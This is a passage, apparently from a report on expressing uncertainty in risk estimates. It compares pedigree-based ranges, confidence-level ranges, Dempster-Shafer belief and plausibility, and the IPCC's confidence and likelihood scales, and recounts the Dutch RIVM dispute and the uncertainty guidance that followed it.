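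Risk analysts seem to like the side-by-side format. Thekdi and Aven (2025), in *Evaluating risk analyst views on uncertainty and knowledge aspects*, asked analysts to compare several ways of describing a risk and found that the most appropriate ones added judgements of uncertainty and knowledge to probabilities. But Aven helped to design the scheme, and ministers may not share analysts' preferences. The format may be most useful in fields where people would otherwise refuse to give numbers. Askeland, Flage and Aven (2017), in *Moving beyond probabilities*, point out that many security experts avoid probabilities because they think nobody can determine meaningful ones, but those experts still have to decide which threats to deal with first.

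### A wider range

An analyst can also use the rating to stretch the range around a number. ecoinvent, a database of the energy, materials and pollution involved in making products, does this when it lacks a full set of measurements. Each figure gets a score from 1 (best) to 5 on reliability, on completeness, and on how closely the data match the time, place and technology in question. Each score adds a fixed amount of variance:

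V = V(basic) + V(reliability) + V(completeness) + V(time) + V(place) + V(technology)

The 95 per cent range then runs from x ÷ k to x × k, where x is the figure and k = e^(2√V). The limits are found by dividing and multiplying x by k because the variances apply to the logarithm of x. ecoinvent includes a basic variance because even perfect data fluctuate over time and contain measurement errors.

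The original variances, like the scores, came from expert judgement. In *Refining the pedigree matrix approach in ecoinvent*, Ciroth (2012) tried to base the variances on data. For the technology score, Ciroth measured how much emissions figures varied within a narrow type of car, a mid-sized diesel that met a particular European standard and drove in the city. Ciroth then added other kinds of driving, then other engine sizes and standards, then very old cars, and finally petrol cars. The increase in variation at each step became the factor for the corresponding score. In *Empirically based uncertainty factors for the pedigree matrix in ecoinvent*, Ciroth, Muller and colleagues (2013) explain that they used data from outside the database to avoid circular reasoning.

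The table below applies both sets of variances to an invented figure of 100 kilowatt-hours for a factory process's electricity use. In the example, an industry expert estimated the figure from a related process at a single site, using eight-year-old data from a region with similar production conditions. Ciroth gives the factors as geometric standard deviations, so each variance in the last column is the square of the factor's natural logarithm.

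| Source of uncertainty | Score | Original variance | Variance from Ciroth's factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | – | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| Reliability | 4 | 0.008 | 0.275 |
| Completeness | 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Time | 3 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Place | 3 | 0.0001 | 0.006 |
| Technology | 4 | 0.04 | 0.536 |
| Total | | 0.053 | 0.833 |
| 95 per cent range (kWh) | | 63 to 158 | 16 to 621 |

With perfect scores, the range would be 95 to 105. The pedigree scores are the same in both columns, so the difference between the two ranges comes entirely from how the scores are converted into variances. Ciroth calls the new factors tentative, and their basis is narrow because most of the data concern transport and the completeness factors come from a sampling study of yoghurt cups. A second car database gave a technology factor of 1.07 for a score of 3, compared with 1.65 from the first. However, Weidema,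 Bauer and colleagues (2013), in *Overview and methodology*, the guideline for the database, concede that the original values for reliability and technology may be too low. The GHG Protocol, which publishes standards for measuring greenhouse gas emissions, has a similar formula, and its factors also rest on expert judgement.

An official could apply the same idea to the attack estimate, stretching the odds instead of the probability so that no value exceeds 100 per cent. With the total variances in the table, 10 per cent becomes either 7 to 15 per cent or 2 to 41 per cent. Readers already know what a range is, so they don't have to learn a new scale.

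But analysts have no good way to choose the variances for an AI catastrophe. Ciroth could measure how much worse poor data are by comparing them with good data on cars, but nobody has a collection of well-measured catastrophe probabilities. Even ecoinvent leaves out serious accidents such as Chernobyl, and its ranges do not cover mistakes in the underlying model. The formula also stretches the range by the same factor in both directions, as if poor data were as likely to be too high as too low, which was not true of the Delphi-Facebook vaccination survey. And unless the analyst also prints the scores, readers cannot tell whether a range of 2 to 41 per cent is wide because the evidence is poor or because the world varies a lot.

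### Ranges at several levels of confidence

A proposal for the IPCC's sixth round of reports takes a different approach to width. A panel can usually be more confident in a vague statement than in a precise one, so it could give several ranges for the same probability, with wider ranges at higher levels of confidence. For the attack estimate, the panel might report these invented figures:

| Confidence | Probability of an attack |
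|---|---|
| Low | 5 to 18 per cent |
| Medium | 3 to 30 per cent |
| High | 0.1 to 60 per cent |

Here the confidence rating applies to the probability range, not to the attack. This removes an apparent contradiction in the IPCC's fifth report, which estimates how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The report gives a probability of at least 66 per cent, with high confidence, that the warming would be between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, and a probability of at most 10 per cent, with medium confidence, that it would be more than 6 °C. The first statement leaves at most about a third for everything outside 1.5 to 4.5 °C, so it implies, with high confidence, that the chance of more than 6 °C is at most about a third. If each outcome could have only one confidence rating, the two statements would contradict each other about warming above 6 °C. If the rating belongs to the probability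 range, both can be true, since there is good evidence for "at most a tenth" and better evidence for "at most a third".

Mathematically, each level of confidence has its own set of probability distributions. The medium-confidence set contains every distribution in the low-confidence set and some more, and the high-confidence set contains all of those and more again. The range at each level runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives. An editor can use this to check a report for consistency. A panel that gave 3 to 30 per cent with medium confidence but 5 to 25 per cent with high confidence would contradict itself. A panel with high confidence that the chance of more than a thousand deaths is below 60 per cent must be at least as confident that the chance of more than a million deaths is below 60 per cent.

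The ranges can also be used directly in a decision. Suppose a safeguard is worth its cost if the chance of an attack is above 2 per cent. The whole medium-confidence range is above 2 per cent, but part of the high-confidence range is not, so the case for the safeguard holds with medium confidence but not with high confidence. A minister who wants high confidence before spending public money would not buy it. A minister who wants high confidence that the country can safely do without it would buy it, because the high-confidence range goes up to 60 per cent. The minister still has to decide which side must prove its case, and it is probably better to make that choice openly than to have an analyst make it quietly.

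The mathematics does not determine how wide the ranges should be, so two panels could mean different things by "high confidence". On questions where experts know little, the high-confidence range might be too wide to guide a decision. The width would still be worth knowing, but a minister who reads three ranges could easily remember only the narrowest.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn proposes a more radical change for AI risk, based on a theory of evidence that the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed. In this theory, belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. Suppose a witness who is 80 per cent reliable accuses someone of murder, and there is no other evidence. The belief in guilt is 0.8. The other 20 per cent does not count towards innocence, because an accusation from an unreliable witness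 is not evidence either way, so the belief in innocence is 0 and the plausibility of guilt is 1.

Lohn's triplet [C, N, I] lists the evidence for a star, the evidence against it and the ignorance. For the die with three unseen faces, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The belief in a star is 1/6 and its plausibility is 1/6 + 3/6, or 4/6. If the player saw all the faces, belief and plausibility would both equal the ordinary probability.

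The theory becomes more complicated when an analyst combines sources. Lohn imagines two experts who put their confidence in a catastrophe at 15 and 20 per cent. Suppose first that they count everything else as evidence against it, which gives the triplets [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other:

- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
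- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Two popular rules differ in how they handle the conflict. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest, so the belief in catastrophe is 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 0.042. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.03 + 0.29, or 0.32.

An analyst could also decide that the experts' remaining 85 and 80 per cent was ignorance, or that each expert is only 30 per cent reliable. If the experts have read the same articles, their opinions are not independent, and Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the square roots of the two experts' figures and rescales the results to add up to one. The table shows the results for the same two opinions. The pooled figure treats the experts as having no ignorance.

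| Treatment of the two experts | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance, either rule | 0.32 | 1 |
| The rest is evidence against, Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The rest is evidence against, Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, 30% reliable, Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, 30% reliable, Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Evidence against, logarithmic pooling | 0.17 | 0.17 |

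Combining two experts' estimates of 15 and 20 per cent can produce a belief anywhere from 3 to 32 per cent, depending on the rule used. The lowest figures come from treating each expert's estimate as independent evidence, mostly against catastrophe, so that their doubts reinforce each other. That is hard to justify for AI experts, who argue about much the same papers and events. Lohn calls the "strange and varied outcomes" of the different rules an important shortcoming. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, two doctors are each 99 per cent sure of a different diagnosis and give 1 per cent to the same third one. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and gives the third diagnosis a belief of 100 per cent.

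The word "plausible" may also mislead. In ordinary English, calling a disaster plausible implies there is some reason to think it could happen. In this theory, a disaster that nobody has studied has a plausibility of 1. Lohn accepts that high ignorance could produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and lead to more aggressive policy. An official who saw only a plausibility of 0.997 would be badly misinformed if the belief was 0.001.

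### Turning evidence back into a probability

Lohn's formula for the probability that a triplet implies, p = C/(C + N), gives a sensible 1/3 for the die but fails badly elsewhere. It gives a probability of 1 for the triplet [0.01, 0, 0.99], which represents an expert with slight evidence for catastrophe, none against it and a great deal of ignorance. It also gives 1 for both of Lohn's experts when the rest of their triplets is ignorance. For an expert with no evidence, the formula divides zero by zero.

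Lohn notes that a Bayesian would in effect treat ignorance as an even chance. That suggests another conversion, which gives half of the ignorance to each side, so that p = C + I/2. The two formulas give very different answers for some of Lohn's triplets:

| Triplet [C, N, I] | C/(C + N) | C + I/2 |
|---|---|---|
| The die, [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Slight evidence for, none against, [0.01, 0, 0.99] | 1 | 0.505 |
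| Worried but mostly ignorant, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.25 | 0.499 |
| Sceptical and half ignorant, [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.001 | 0.25 |

Splitting the ignorance evenly fixes the absurd case, but it moves the estimate of anyone who admits to ignorance towards 50 per cent. The sceptic's probability of catastrophe rises from one in a thousand to one in four. The result also depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. Total ignorance gives catastrophe a probability of 1/2 if the only outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, but it gives extinction 1/3 if the outcomes are "no harm", "thousands dead" and "extinction".

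The obvious fix is to let the analyst choose what share of the ignorance to assign to catastrophe, perhaps from how often comparable disasters have happened. With a share of 1 per cent, the expert with slight evidence and no counter-evidence gets about 2 per cent, which sounds reasonable. But that share is itself a probability that somebody had to judge before seeing the evidence. The triplet can show how much of the final figure depends on that judgement, but cannot replace it.

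### Is one probability enough?

Many Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief that people update with evidence, would say that all four methods are unnecessary for making decisions. Suppose an analyst thinks the true chance of an attack is either 1 per cent or 19 per cent and finds the two equally likely. The analyst's probability of an attack is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 19, or 10 per cent. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) point out that any distribution over possible probabilities averages out to a single number. If an attack would cost £1 billion, the expected loss is £100 million, the same as if the analyst were sure that the chance was 10 per cent.

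The objection is sound for a single decision that nobody can delay or revise, as Knight conceded. It is also a reason not to move poorly understood risks up a category, since the probability should already reflect what the analyst thinks about the missing knowledge. A minister who wants to be cautious can put a higher value on avoiding deaths without changing the probability.

A quality rating can indicate how far the probability would move if new evidence came in. The biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis calls this resilience, and recommends giving a precise probability along with an estimate of how much it might change after more work. The IPCC gave the same range for the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, 1.5 to 4.5 °C, in 1990 and 2013, but by 2013 much more research supported it, so a single new study was less likely to change it.

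The value of further research depends on how resilient the probability is. Suppose a safeguard costs £150 million and would prevent the £1 billion loss. At 10 per cent, the expected loss is only £100 million, so the minister should not buy it. Suppose also that a study could reveal whether the true chance is 1 or 19 per cent. The minister would buy the safeguard at 19 per cent, and at 1 per cent would do nothing and face an expected loss of £10 million. The average cost would be £80 million instead of £100 million, so the study is worth up to £20 million. If the study could only move the estimate to 9 or 11 per cent, as with a well-measured risk, it would be worth nothing, because the minister would not buy the safeguard either way.

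This reply does not fully justify the ratings, because weak evidence and low resilience are different things. If the experts could learn little about an attack from any available study, their probability might stay at 10 per cent for years, however weak its basis. The minister can learn from a rating of "weak knowledge" that the number might be wrong, but not whether spending £20 million would help to find out.

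Ministers also have another reason to want a rating, because the Bayesian objection concerns a person's own final probability and a minister receives somebody else's. If the minister put the chance at 1 per cent before reading the briefing, a figure of 10 per cent from a panel with good evidence should change that estimate much more than the same figure from twelve hurried replies. A good Bayesian needs to know the quality of the source to make that adjustment.

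The most useful way to report the attack estimate might be "10 per cent, and one good experiment would probably move it to about 1 or 19". The possible later values have to average out to the current one, so readers can check the statement for consistency. Once somebody runs the experiment, they can also see whether the probability moved as far as the experts expected, which they couldn't do with a label like "weak knowledge".

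## The IPCC's confidence and likelihood scales

The IPCC has used the first of these methods, a rating beside a probability, on thousands of findings. Every five to eight years, hundreds of scientists review the published literature and write a report in three volumes. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the effects of climate change and how people can adapt, and Working Group III ways to cut emissions. Each volume has a Summary for Policymakers, which government delegates approve line by line.

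*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules that authors followed for the fifth and sixth reports. It has two scales, one for confidence and one for likelihood. Each term on the likelihood scale stands for a fixed range of probability, such as "likely" for 66 to 100 per cent.

### From evidence to a confidence rating

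IPCC authors first assess the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence for a finding, and rate it limited, medium or robust. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good evidence point the same way. The authors then grade agreement as low, medium or high. *The IPCC AR5 guidance note on consistent treatment of uncertainties* (Mastrandrea, Mach and colleagues, 2011) explains that agreement means consensus across the scientific community, not just among a chapter's authors. Agreement differs from consistency, because a set of poor studies can all point the same way without convincing the field.

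A finding's grades for evidence and agreement place it in one of nine categories. If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, authors give a confidence rating or a probability. If only one of these conditions holds, they do so when they can. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only the two grades.

A confidence rating combines the grades for evidence and agreement into one of five levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Two teams with the same grades may choose different levels, as long as confidence tends to rise with both grades.

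Merging the evidence and agreement grades loses information. Limited evidence with high agreement and robust evidence with low agreement can both be rated medium confidence. In the first case, nearly all scientists agree on the basis of a few studies, and more research would be a useful check. In the second, scientists disagree about what many studies mean, so another study of the same kind may not settle the dispute. Averaging pedigree scores hides the same kind of difference.

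Authors must also write a traceable account, the IPCC's term for a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence and agreement behind each main finding. It serves the same purpose as a pedigree but is written in prose. A reader who doubts a rating in the summary can follow a reference to the chapter and see why the authors chose it.

The guidance advises teams on how to reach a judgement. Groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and they stick too closely to figures from earlier reports. One remedy is for each author to write down a private assessment before the discussion starts.

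### From confidence to a likelihood term

Authors add a likelihood term only if they can give a probability, which may come from statistics, computer models or expert elicitation. They should normally do so only when their confidence is high or very high, and they can then omit the confidence rating. If their confidence is lower, they must state it beside the likelihood term.

| Likelihood term | Probability |
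|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99 to 100 per cent |
| Extremely likely* | 95 to 100 per cent |
| Very likely | 90 to 100 per cent |
| Likely | 66 to 100 per cent |
| More likely than not* | Above 50 to 100 per cent |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66 per cent |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33 per cent |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10 per cent |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0 to 5 per cent |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1 per cent |

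*\* Extra terms for occasional use.*

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 99 per cent is also "likely". Authors who have a more exact figure should give it instead of a term. They should not use "about as likely as not" for a question they know nothing about, because that would treat ignorance as an even chance.

How far authors go depends on what they know about the quantity in question:

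| What the authors know | What they report |
|---|---|
| Too little to measure it or explain what drives it | Evidence and agreement only |
| Whether it will rise or fall | Confidence, if possible |
| Its order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible |
| A range of values | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood term or a probability |
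| A full probability distribution | The distribution, or a set of percentiles |

The minister's 10 per cent estimate for an AI-enabled attack would stop at the top row. An IPCC author would write "limited evidence, low agreement" and leave out both the confidence rating and the 10 per cent. That is honest, but the minister would not learn whether the panel's answer was 10 per cent or 0.01 per cent.

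### A finding from the sixth report

The sixth report, whose physical science volume came out in 2021, estimates that human-caused warming from the late nineteenth century to 2010–2019 was likely between 0.8 and 1.3 °C.

They had three main studies, which put the figure at 0.89 to 1.17 °C, 0.92 to 1.30 °C and 0.94 to 1.22 °C. The teams used different statistical methods, and all three ranges overlap from 0.94 to 1.17 °C. A chapter team could reasonably call this evidence robust and the agreement high. The finding carries no confidence rating, so under the rules a reader should take confidence to be high or very high.

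The last step was to assign a probability. Each study's range was meant to cover the true value with 90 per cent probability, which corresponds to "very likely". The IPCC took the narrowest range, in tenths of a degree, that contained all three ranges, which was 0.8 to 1.3 °C, and called it "likely" instead of "very likely". The fifth report made the same change to a similar finding and explained that this allowed for "residual sources of uncertainty", since the studies relied on simplifications that their own statistics did not cover.

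The authors allowed for error twice, by widening the range and by weakening the term. This was probably wise, given how badly the Delphi-Facebook survey's intervals performed when its assumptions failed. But a reader of the summary can't see either adjustment. Someone who takes "likely" to mean about two in three would infer a one in three chance that the true figure was outside the range, although each study gave only a 10 per cent chance that it was outside a narrower range.

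### How the rules changed

According to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the IPCC, only Working Group I used uncertainty language in the first report, in 1990. Working Group II added confidence statements in the second report, in 1995. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider then wrote the first common guidance, for the third report in 2001. Working Groups I and II used it, but each chapter team adapted it to its own literature, and Working Group III did not use it.

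The IPCC (2005) issued new guidance for its fourth report, published in 2007, which let its working groups choose between several approaches. Working Group I favoured likelihood terms and Working Group II favoured confidence ratings. Working Group III used only the grades for evidence and agreement, because its authors thought these suited the disciplines they were assessing. Confidence ratings were tied to numbers at the time, with "high confidence" meaning about an 8 in 10 chance of being right. This made them hard to distinguish from likelihood terms, and Working Groups I and II used the two scales inconsistently.

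The InterAcademy Council, a body that represents national science academies, reviewed the IPCC in 2010, after a scandal over errors in the 2007 report. It recommended Working Group III's approach for all three working groups. Mastrandrea and colleagues adopted part of this advice. They told authors to assess evidence and agreement first for every finding, but to go on to confidence and likelihood where possible. They also removed the numbers from the confidence scale and told authors that a confidence rating is not a probability.

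The IPCC's statements on the cause of global warming show how wording can strengthen as evidence accumulates. In 1995, Working Group I wrote that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate. In 2001 it reported stronger evidence that humans had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. In 2007 it said greenhouse gases from human activity had "very likely" caused most of the warming since the middle of the twentieth century. In 2021 it stated as fact, without a rating, that humans had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land, which the rules allow when the evidence is overwhelming. The claim changed from one report to the next, so the statements are not strictly comparable, but a reader could still follow the direction.

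The IPCC kept the 2010 rules for its sixth report so that it would be consistent with the fifth. For the seventh, a proposal before the IPCC (2025) called for two workshops, held together, on representing different kinds of knowledge and on assessment methods. They were to produce recommendations for the Panel and the author teams before the authors' first meeting. The IPCC (2026) then scheduled the expert review of the first draft of the physical science volume for 10 August to 2 October 2026. Adopting a new scale after that would mean regrading chapters that reviewers had already read.

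### What the counts show

Katharine Mach and colleagues (2017), several of whom had worked on the IPCC's guidance, compared the fourth and fifth reports. They found that authors used more uncertainty terms in the fifth report and favored confidence ratings more, and that low-certainty findings were rarer in its Summaries for Policymakers.

These trends continued in three shorter special reports. The summaries of the fourth report averaged 4.3 uncertainty terms per page, while those of the two 2019 special reports, on land and on oceans and ice, averaged about 11. Confidence ratings made up 79 per cent of the terms in the summary of the 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, 94 per cent in the land summary and 98.5 per cent in the oceans and ice summary. Grades for evidence and agreement made up none of the terms in the 1.5 °C summary and no more than 1.5 per cent in the other two, although they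 were still common in the chapters. A policymaker who sees "medium confidence" in a summary therefore has to read the chapter to find out whether the studies are few or the scientists disagree.

The choice of scale also depends on who is writing. In the 1.5 °C report, one chapter contained 71 per cent of the likelihood terms, and 42 per cent of the report's authors with Working Group I experience worked on it. Most people who study land use or social effects lack the models that physical scientists use to produce probabilities.

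Molina and Abadal (2021), in *The Evolution of Communicating the Uncertainty of Climate Change to Policymakers*, took a longer view. They rated 837 statements from the policymakers' summaries of four reports on a five-point scale of certainty. These are their results, with the top two points and the bottom two combined:

| Report | Statements | High or very high | Medium | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
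| Second (1995) | 383 | 33% | 47% | 20% |
| Third (2001) | 172 | 43% | 47% | 10% |
| Fourth (2007) | 87 | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| Fifth (2014) | 195 | 70% | 26% | 4% |

The trend is large, but the figures are rough. The earlier reports had no fixed vocabulary for certainty, so Molina and Abadal had to decide how much lay behind phrases such as "would probably" or "several models indicate". The 1995 figures come from the three working groups' summaries and the later ones from summaries of a synthesis report, which may select the firmest findings. For the fifth report, they also coded "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as very low certainty. But calling something very unlikely is a confident claim, so the true share of poorly supported findings in 2014 may be lower than 4 per cent.

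Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*. They counted 1,979 confidence ratings and 1,212 likelihood terms in Working Group I's volume of the fifth report. In that volume's Summary for Policymakers, 59 per cent of the confidence ratings were medium or lower, and 58 per cent of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". They called this tone "remarkably conservative" for a field with overwhelming agreement that humans are changing the climate.

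The two results are compatible, because one team studied the physical science volume and the other studied the summary of the whole report. Counting terms is also a poor way to measure how certain scientists are about climate change. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues counted rated findings, so they left out facts that IPCC authors considered too well established to rate. Many likelihood terms also describe a range that IPCC authors chose. If they had widened the sixth report's range of 0.8 to 1.3 °C far enough, they could have called it "very likely" without any new evidence.

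### Why low confidence disappeared

The simplest explanation for the decline in low ratings is that scientists learned more. Molina and Abadal point out that the number of articles labelled "climate change" in the Scopus database rose from 2,500 in 2000 to 27,000 in 2019. But greater knowledge does not explain why low-confidence findings remained fairly common in the chapters of the special reports and nearly vanished from their summaries.

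Few low-confidence findings appear in the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, partly because the 2010 rules say authors should reserve "low" and "very low" confidence for areas of major concern and explain why they are presenting the finding. In interviews, authors who worked on the 2019 reports added that space in the summary was scarce and that they expected governments to ask why a report included findings its authors weren't sure of. Some low-confidence findings were included when policymakers had a particular interest in them, but the authors had to defend them.

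A summary that leaves out weakly supported findings gives a biased picture of what scientists know, and the omissions can matter a great deal for planning. The fourth report left the rapid flow of ice from the polar ice sheets out of its sea-level assessment because scientists could not assess it, though the report noted the omission. An engineer who built a sea wall to match the middle of the projected range would have prepared only for the best-understood part of the danger. To correct this, the 2010 guidance encouraged authors to report unlikely outcomes with severe consequences. That advice is in tension with the rule on low confidence, since knowledge of such outcomes is often poor.

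Governments also argue over the terms themselves. At the online meeting in 2021 that approved the physical science summary, the Saudi Arabian delegation objected to "unequivocally" and argued against "dominant" because it was not one of the IPCC's defined terms. Germany's delegation asked why the summary called it "virtually certain" that land would keep warming more than the ocean instead of stating it as a fact. The authors replied that natural variation could temporarily mask the difference. Ratings inform readers, but opponents of a finding can also use them to contest it. According to *Uncertainty*, the Saudi delegation used the demand for numbers to slow the meeting down and cast doubt on statements that authors could not easily quantify.

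### What a likelihood with medium confidence means

Experts still disagree about what it means to attach medium confidence to a probability. The fifth report did this when it put the chance of more than 6 °C of warming at no more than 10 per cent.

On one reading, both scales measure how strongly authors believe a finding. They use likelihood terms when they have numbers and confidence ratings when they don't, and "very likely" means about the same as "very high confidence". One author of a 2019 report described the scales this way. This reading made sense in 2007, when confidence ratings had numbers attached, but it would mean that the statement about 6 °C rates the same thing twice. If the authors doubted their analysis, they should have included that doubt in the likelihood term, as the IPCC did in its estimate of human-caused warming.

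Most authors interviewed took the other common view, in which a likelihood term gives the probability calculated in an analysis and a confidence rating indicates how much to trust that analysis. On this view, the 10 per cent leaves out the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose the minister assumes that medium confidence means an even chance that the analysis is sound, and thinks the probability would be 30 per cent if it isn't. The overall probability is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30, or 20 per cent, which is twice the printed maximum. The guidance rules out this use of a confidence rating but offers no other way to combine the two.

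The problem also affects likelihood terms that appear alone. Authors disagree about whether the unstated "high confidence" applies to the model or to the conclusion. The difference is large for "more likely than not", because a team may fully trust a model that gives an outcome a 55 per cent chance and still have little confidence that the outcome will happen.

Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that a likelihood term is a score for how well a claim fits the evidence, according to the best method the IPCC authors have, and is not quite a probability in either of the usual senses. The main example is the 0.8 to 1.3 °C range, which is based on three studies. One was Bayesian, and another used classical statistics and reported an ordinary confidence interval. Merging the two gives a number that is neither a degree of belief nor a long-run frequency.

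This interpretation suggests a rule for handling doubt. If authors are fairly sure that a missing source of error would weaken the support for a finding, they should lower the likelihood term. If they don't know which way it would push the result, they should keep the likelihood term and lower the confidence rating. The rule is sensible, but Dethier notes that IPCC authors don't follow it consistently.

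The philosopher Eric Winsberg offers a rival account, in which the likelihood is a real probability and confidence describes its resilience. The statement about 6 °C would then mean that the probability is currently at most 10 per cent, but that further research could easily change it. This account is much more useful to a minister who has to weigh costs against benefits. Dethier's account fits what IPCC authors do, but it means that a minister can't safely use the likelihoods in such a calculation. The strongest evidence for Dethier's account is the merged range, since possibly no scientist ever held that range as a personal belief.

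Both accounts interpret rules that don't settle the question, and it would be easier to change the rules. One way is the proposal to give wider probability ranges at higher levels of confidence. Mach and colleagues, as summarised by Herrando-Pérez and colleagues, suggested keeping the likelihood terms but replacing confidence with five unranked descriptions of scientific understanding: limited, emerging, medium, divergent and robust. Nobody would mistake "emerging" for a probability, and "divergent" would show disagreement that "medium confidence" hides.

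### What made the scales workable

Despite these faults, nearly all the authors interviewed thought the system worked reasonably well, and they had advantages that a small team would lack. Above all, they had a lot of evidence to grade, and it is much easier to judge whether evidence is robust with dozens of studies from rival teams than with two. Many of the central questions are also about physical quantities that scientists keep measuring, so authors could return to the same question in successive reports and revise the answer.

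The IPCC also benefited from having six years between its third and fourth reports and about as long before its fifth. It revised the guidance before both the fourth and the fifth. Chapter teams could debate ratings, send drafts through several rounds of review, and draw on presentations about the scales at their first three meetings. The working groups also had many authors, and separate editors checked that each team dealt with reviewers' comments.

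The ratings got worse when these conditions weakened. The special reports had shorter schedules, and their authors blamed lack of time and training for much of the inconsistent language. Most of them did this work unpaid, on top of their normal jobs. Some teams added ratings at the end, once they knew which findings would reach the summary. The 2019 land report used "likely" in its everyday sense about future changes in land use, without assigning a probability. Authors also merged separately rated findings into a broader one with a single rating, a practice the guidance does not cover.

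The IPCC's confidence scale rewards many independent studies, so it doesn't easily fit the findings of anthropologists, who often study a single community in depth. *Uncertainty* argues that such work rarely becomes a "key finding", so policymakers may never hear of it, even when it could help explain why people do or don't adapt to a changing climate.

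## How environmental and health agencies rate evidence

The IPCC has years to prepare a report, but government agencies publish advice every year, or within weeks of a food scare, and their staff have to fit any rating of the evidence around other work. The Dutch government's environmental scientists began rating evidence routinely after a public dispute about how reliable their numbers were.

### The Dutch dispute of 1999

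On 20 January 1999, the newspaper *Trouw* published criticism of the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM) by Hans de Kwaadsteniet, a senior statistician there, under the front-page headline "Environmental Institute Lies and Deceives". According to *Simulation Uncertainty and the Challenge of Postnormal Science* (Petersen, 2006), de Kwaadsteniet had tried for years to convince his superiors that they relied too much on computer simulation and too little on measurement. He thought the institute's yearly State of the Environment report suggested more accuracy than its figures had, because nobody had rigorously compared many of the model results with observations. According to *Uncertainty, assumptions, and value commitments in the knowledge base* (van der Sluijs, 2006), he also objected that RIVM printed single values with too many significant digits and did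 not explain the uncertainty.

RIVM immediately suspended him. It replied that it spent a significant part of its environmental research budget on observations and had not deliberately left out uncertainties. Its environment director, Klaas van Egmond, called models "condensed knowledge" and argued that without them nobody could trace pollution to its sources. That doesn't answer the complaint, even if it is true, because readers can need both a model's results and a warning about them.

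The dispute reached the Dutch parliament within days. The environment minister, Jan Pronk, defended the institute and gave it more money for monitoring. In return, the institute agreed to undergo more regular external reviews and to communicate uncertainty better.

### A checklist short enough to use

RIVM commissioned a guidance system from researchers at Utrecht University, who started work with its staff in September 2001. The first draft was a detailed questionnaire. Janssen, Petersen and colleagues report in *Towards Guidance in Assessing and Communicating Uncertainties* that staff who tried it at a workshop found it thorough but too long to use in every case. The team therefore added a short checklist and a medium-length questionnaire called the Quickscan, and kept the long version for studies that needed it. RIVM's environmental assessment branch, which later became the agency PBL,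 adopted the system in 2003.

The checklist has six statements about how a team has handled its study, covering how it framed the problem, whom it involved, which indicators it chose, how good the available knowledge is, which uncertainties matter and how it will communicate them. The team marks each statement "mostly", "partly" or "hardly" true and explains why it will or won't look further. The statement about knowledge is the closest to a pedigree. To tick "mostly", a team must have compared the quality of knowledge it needs with the quality it has, and agreed with the client what to do about the gap.

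The second edition of *Guidance for uncertainty assessment and communication* (Petersen, Janssen and colleagues, 2013) advises teams with few resources and minor uncertainties to use only the checklist. Teams with ample resources and major uncertainties should also use the Quickscan, the long questionnaire and a guide to communication. The Quickscan lists situations that need extra care, such as an estimate close to a legal limit. It also includes an exercise against overconfidence, in which researchers imagine that the problem has turned out much worse than they expected, explain how that could have happened, and then reconsider their confidence.

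This system is less demanding than NUSAP in one way, because teams don't have to print a score. Pedigree analysis is one of several methods in an accompanying catalogue. A team can follow the guidance properly and tell readers what it doesn't know in just a few well-chosen sentences.

### Fine particles and health

*Exploring the quality of evidence for complex and contested policy decisions* (van der Sluijs, Petersen and colleagues, 2008) applied the guidance to the health risks of particulate matter, the tiny particles in polluted air. Regulators classify these particles by size, as PM10 (up to 10 micrometres across) or PM2.5 (up to 2.5). Many studies had found more illness and death where concentrations were higher, but scientists did not know the mechanism, and there were few long-term studies, most of them American.

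Problem framing, the first item on the checklist, turned out to matter most. Some participants blamed PM2.5, some PM10, and others blamed specific traffic pollutants such as diesel soot. Others thought the main cause was poverty, since people who live beside busy roads often have poor housing, poor diets and more noise. These explanations imply very different policies. If diesel soot does most of the harm, cutting sulphur dioxide from power stations would lower the PM2.5 reading but might do little for health.

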